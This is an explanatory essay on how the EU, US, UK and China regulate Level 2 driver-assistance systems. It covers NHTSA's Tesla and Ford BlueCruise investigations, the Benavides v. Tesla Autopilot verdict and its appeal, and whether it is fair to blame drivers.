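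Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval. The French ministry has asked for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. Loupia (2026), in *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE*, points out that even if the vote succeeds, Tesla will decide when to activate the system in France and on which cars.

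European regulators obtained these changes before most Europeans could use the system, but they may still know little about how it performs afterwards. ETSC complains that the EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving assisted driving, and wants an independent one.

### The United States relies on recalls

American carmakers don't need a regulator's approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets the federal safety standards, none of which sets minimum performance requirements for Level 2 systems or their driver monitoring. NHTSA can investigate once cars are on the road and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. After its BlueCruise investigations, the NTSB (2026) called for standardised performance requirements and more oversight.

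The most important recall so far, in December 2023, covered about two million Teslas. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla responded with a software update that added warnings and checks. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked.

The recall put pressure on one company to improve its monitoring, but it set no standard for how good other makers' monitoring had to be. NHTSA soon looked into Ford's system too, and CBT News' *NHTSA opens initial investigation into Ford BlueCruise* reports that the agency wanted to determine whether BlueCruise kept drivers attentive.

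NHTSA opened that investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. In June 2025 NHTSA told Ford in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) that the agency knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-E cars with BlueCruise, two of them fatal. Updating older cars to Ford's latest software might not fix the problem. The NTSB found that even the newest version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the two fatal crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

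NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's newer system is more about how the car drives. It began in October 2025 and covered 2.88 million cars, according to a Xinhua report in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA had 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. An earlier investigation, opened in October 2024, concerned four crashes in poor visibility.

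An attentive driver might have prevented some of these crashes, and Tesla's instructions required drivers to pay attention. But a regulator can reasonably ask why the system drove through a red light. At a junction, the driver may have only a moment to react after realising that the car won't stop and before it enters the path of other traffic.

The public can learn only so much from the federal crash reports because NHTSA publishes them with parts blacked out. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's systems were reportedly on.

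### China adds a duty to train users

China's mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, which regulates user training as well as the cars themselves, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Tesla began sending its supervised system to some cars in China on 4 December, four weeks before that date. The day before, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told shareholders he expected regulatory approval in both China and the EU that month.

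The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Place | Before a Level 2 system goes on sale | Hands-free driving | Training for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | An authority must approve it | Allowed through exemptions; UN amendments would allow it more widely on motorways | Not required |
| UK | An authority must approve it | Allowed on certain stretches of motorway since 2023 | Not required |
| US | The maker certifies the car; no federal standard covers Level 2 performance | No federal rule against it | Not required |
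| China | It must meet a mandatory standard from 2027 | Ruled out in the April 2026 draft | Covered by the standard |

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known court case on Level 2 began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

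McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes two design faults that Judge Beth Bloom allowed them to argue before a jury. First, Autopilot worked on the two-lane road where the crash happened, although Tesla's instructions limited it to divided highways without cross traffic. Second, Tesla arguably did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention.

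McGee's history with the car supported the second argument. Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. Each time, he could get it back by shifting into park and then back into drive. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called that speculation.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, which implies total compensation of nearly $130 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others.

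It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. In most US states, people who are mainly to blame for their own injuries can't recover damages from someone else who was partly to blame. If McGee had sued and the jury had divided the fault the same way, he would have received nothing in those states. A maker can therefore defeat a customer's claim there even if the jury finds the system defective.

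Tesla has won or settled other cases. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Tesla settled with the family of the driver in the Mountain View crash just before trial, and in September 2026 it settled another suit over a death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Settlements compensate families but give other makers no ruling on what a safe design requires.

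Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Bloom refused to overturn the Benavides verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

### The industry's appeal arguments

In July 2026, business groups argued for Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs had argued that the car lacked a restriction to suitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The groups replied that Florida courts must judge a 2019 car by the technology of 2019, when these features were not standard. They added that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms, and that a maker need not warn about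 a danger as obvious as distracted driving.

The groups also stress that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's safety functions. They argue that makers who have to pay for such reckless use will leave out useful safety technology for fear of lawsuits.

The argument about 2019 technology is weaker for two of the three features, the restriction to mapped highways and the driver-facing camera. General Motors had sold Super Cruise with both since 2017, so although they were unusual, a carmaker could clearly build them.

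It is harder to know whether they would have prevented this crash. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might still have dropped his phone. But he would have had to steer the whole time, which would have given him a strong reason not to reach down for it.

Others object mainly to the size of the award. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the whole verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That cap would cut them from $200 million to a little under $130 million.

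A European court might divide the damages quite differently. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a defect and a careless driver together injure a bystander, the driver's share of the blame doesn't reduce what the maker owes the bystander, though the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the driver later. The bystander would still have to prove that the system was defective, but the directive makes this easier in technically complex cases.

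### Is it fair to blame the driver?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can be blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

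Mütze makes a similar argument about Level 2. The system does most of the driving, but the driver gets the additional job of supervising it. Driving lessons haven't prepared people for this, and psychologists have known for decades that people do it badly. He thinks it is unfair to hold drivers responsible under these conditions.

One argument for holding drivers responsible is that nobody has to turn the system on, and many of the drivers who crashed did something plainly dangerous. McGee was speeding on a road where Tesla's instructions ruled out using the system, and he took his eyes off the road to look for a phone. Tesla told Fortune (2025) that the crash, like many others since the invention of mobile phones, "was caused by a distracted driver". Drivers also have more reason to keep watching if they expect to be held responsible for a crash.

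This reply is convincing for drivers who choose to look at a phone, because the threat of punishment can persuade them to put it away. It is less convincing for someone whose attention drifts after an hour on an empty motorway, or who sees a stopped car and waits a second too long for the system to brake. Punishment can do little about lapses that drivers don't notice. Traffic law doesn't clearly distinguish these cases, and investigators may be unable to tell them apart after a crash.

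Courts can hold both the driver and the maker responsible for a crash. The Benavides jury held McGee mostly responsible for what he did, and Tesla partly responsible for a design that made it easier. The maker may also have information that nobody else has. Tesla's software had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times, and each time he could turn it on again just by shifting into park and back.
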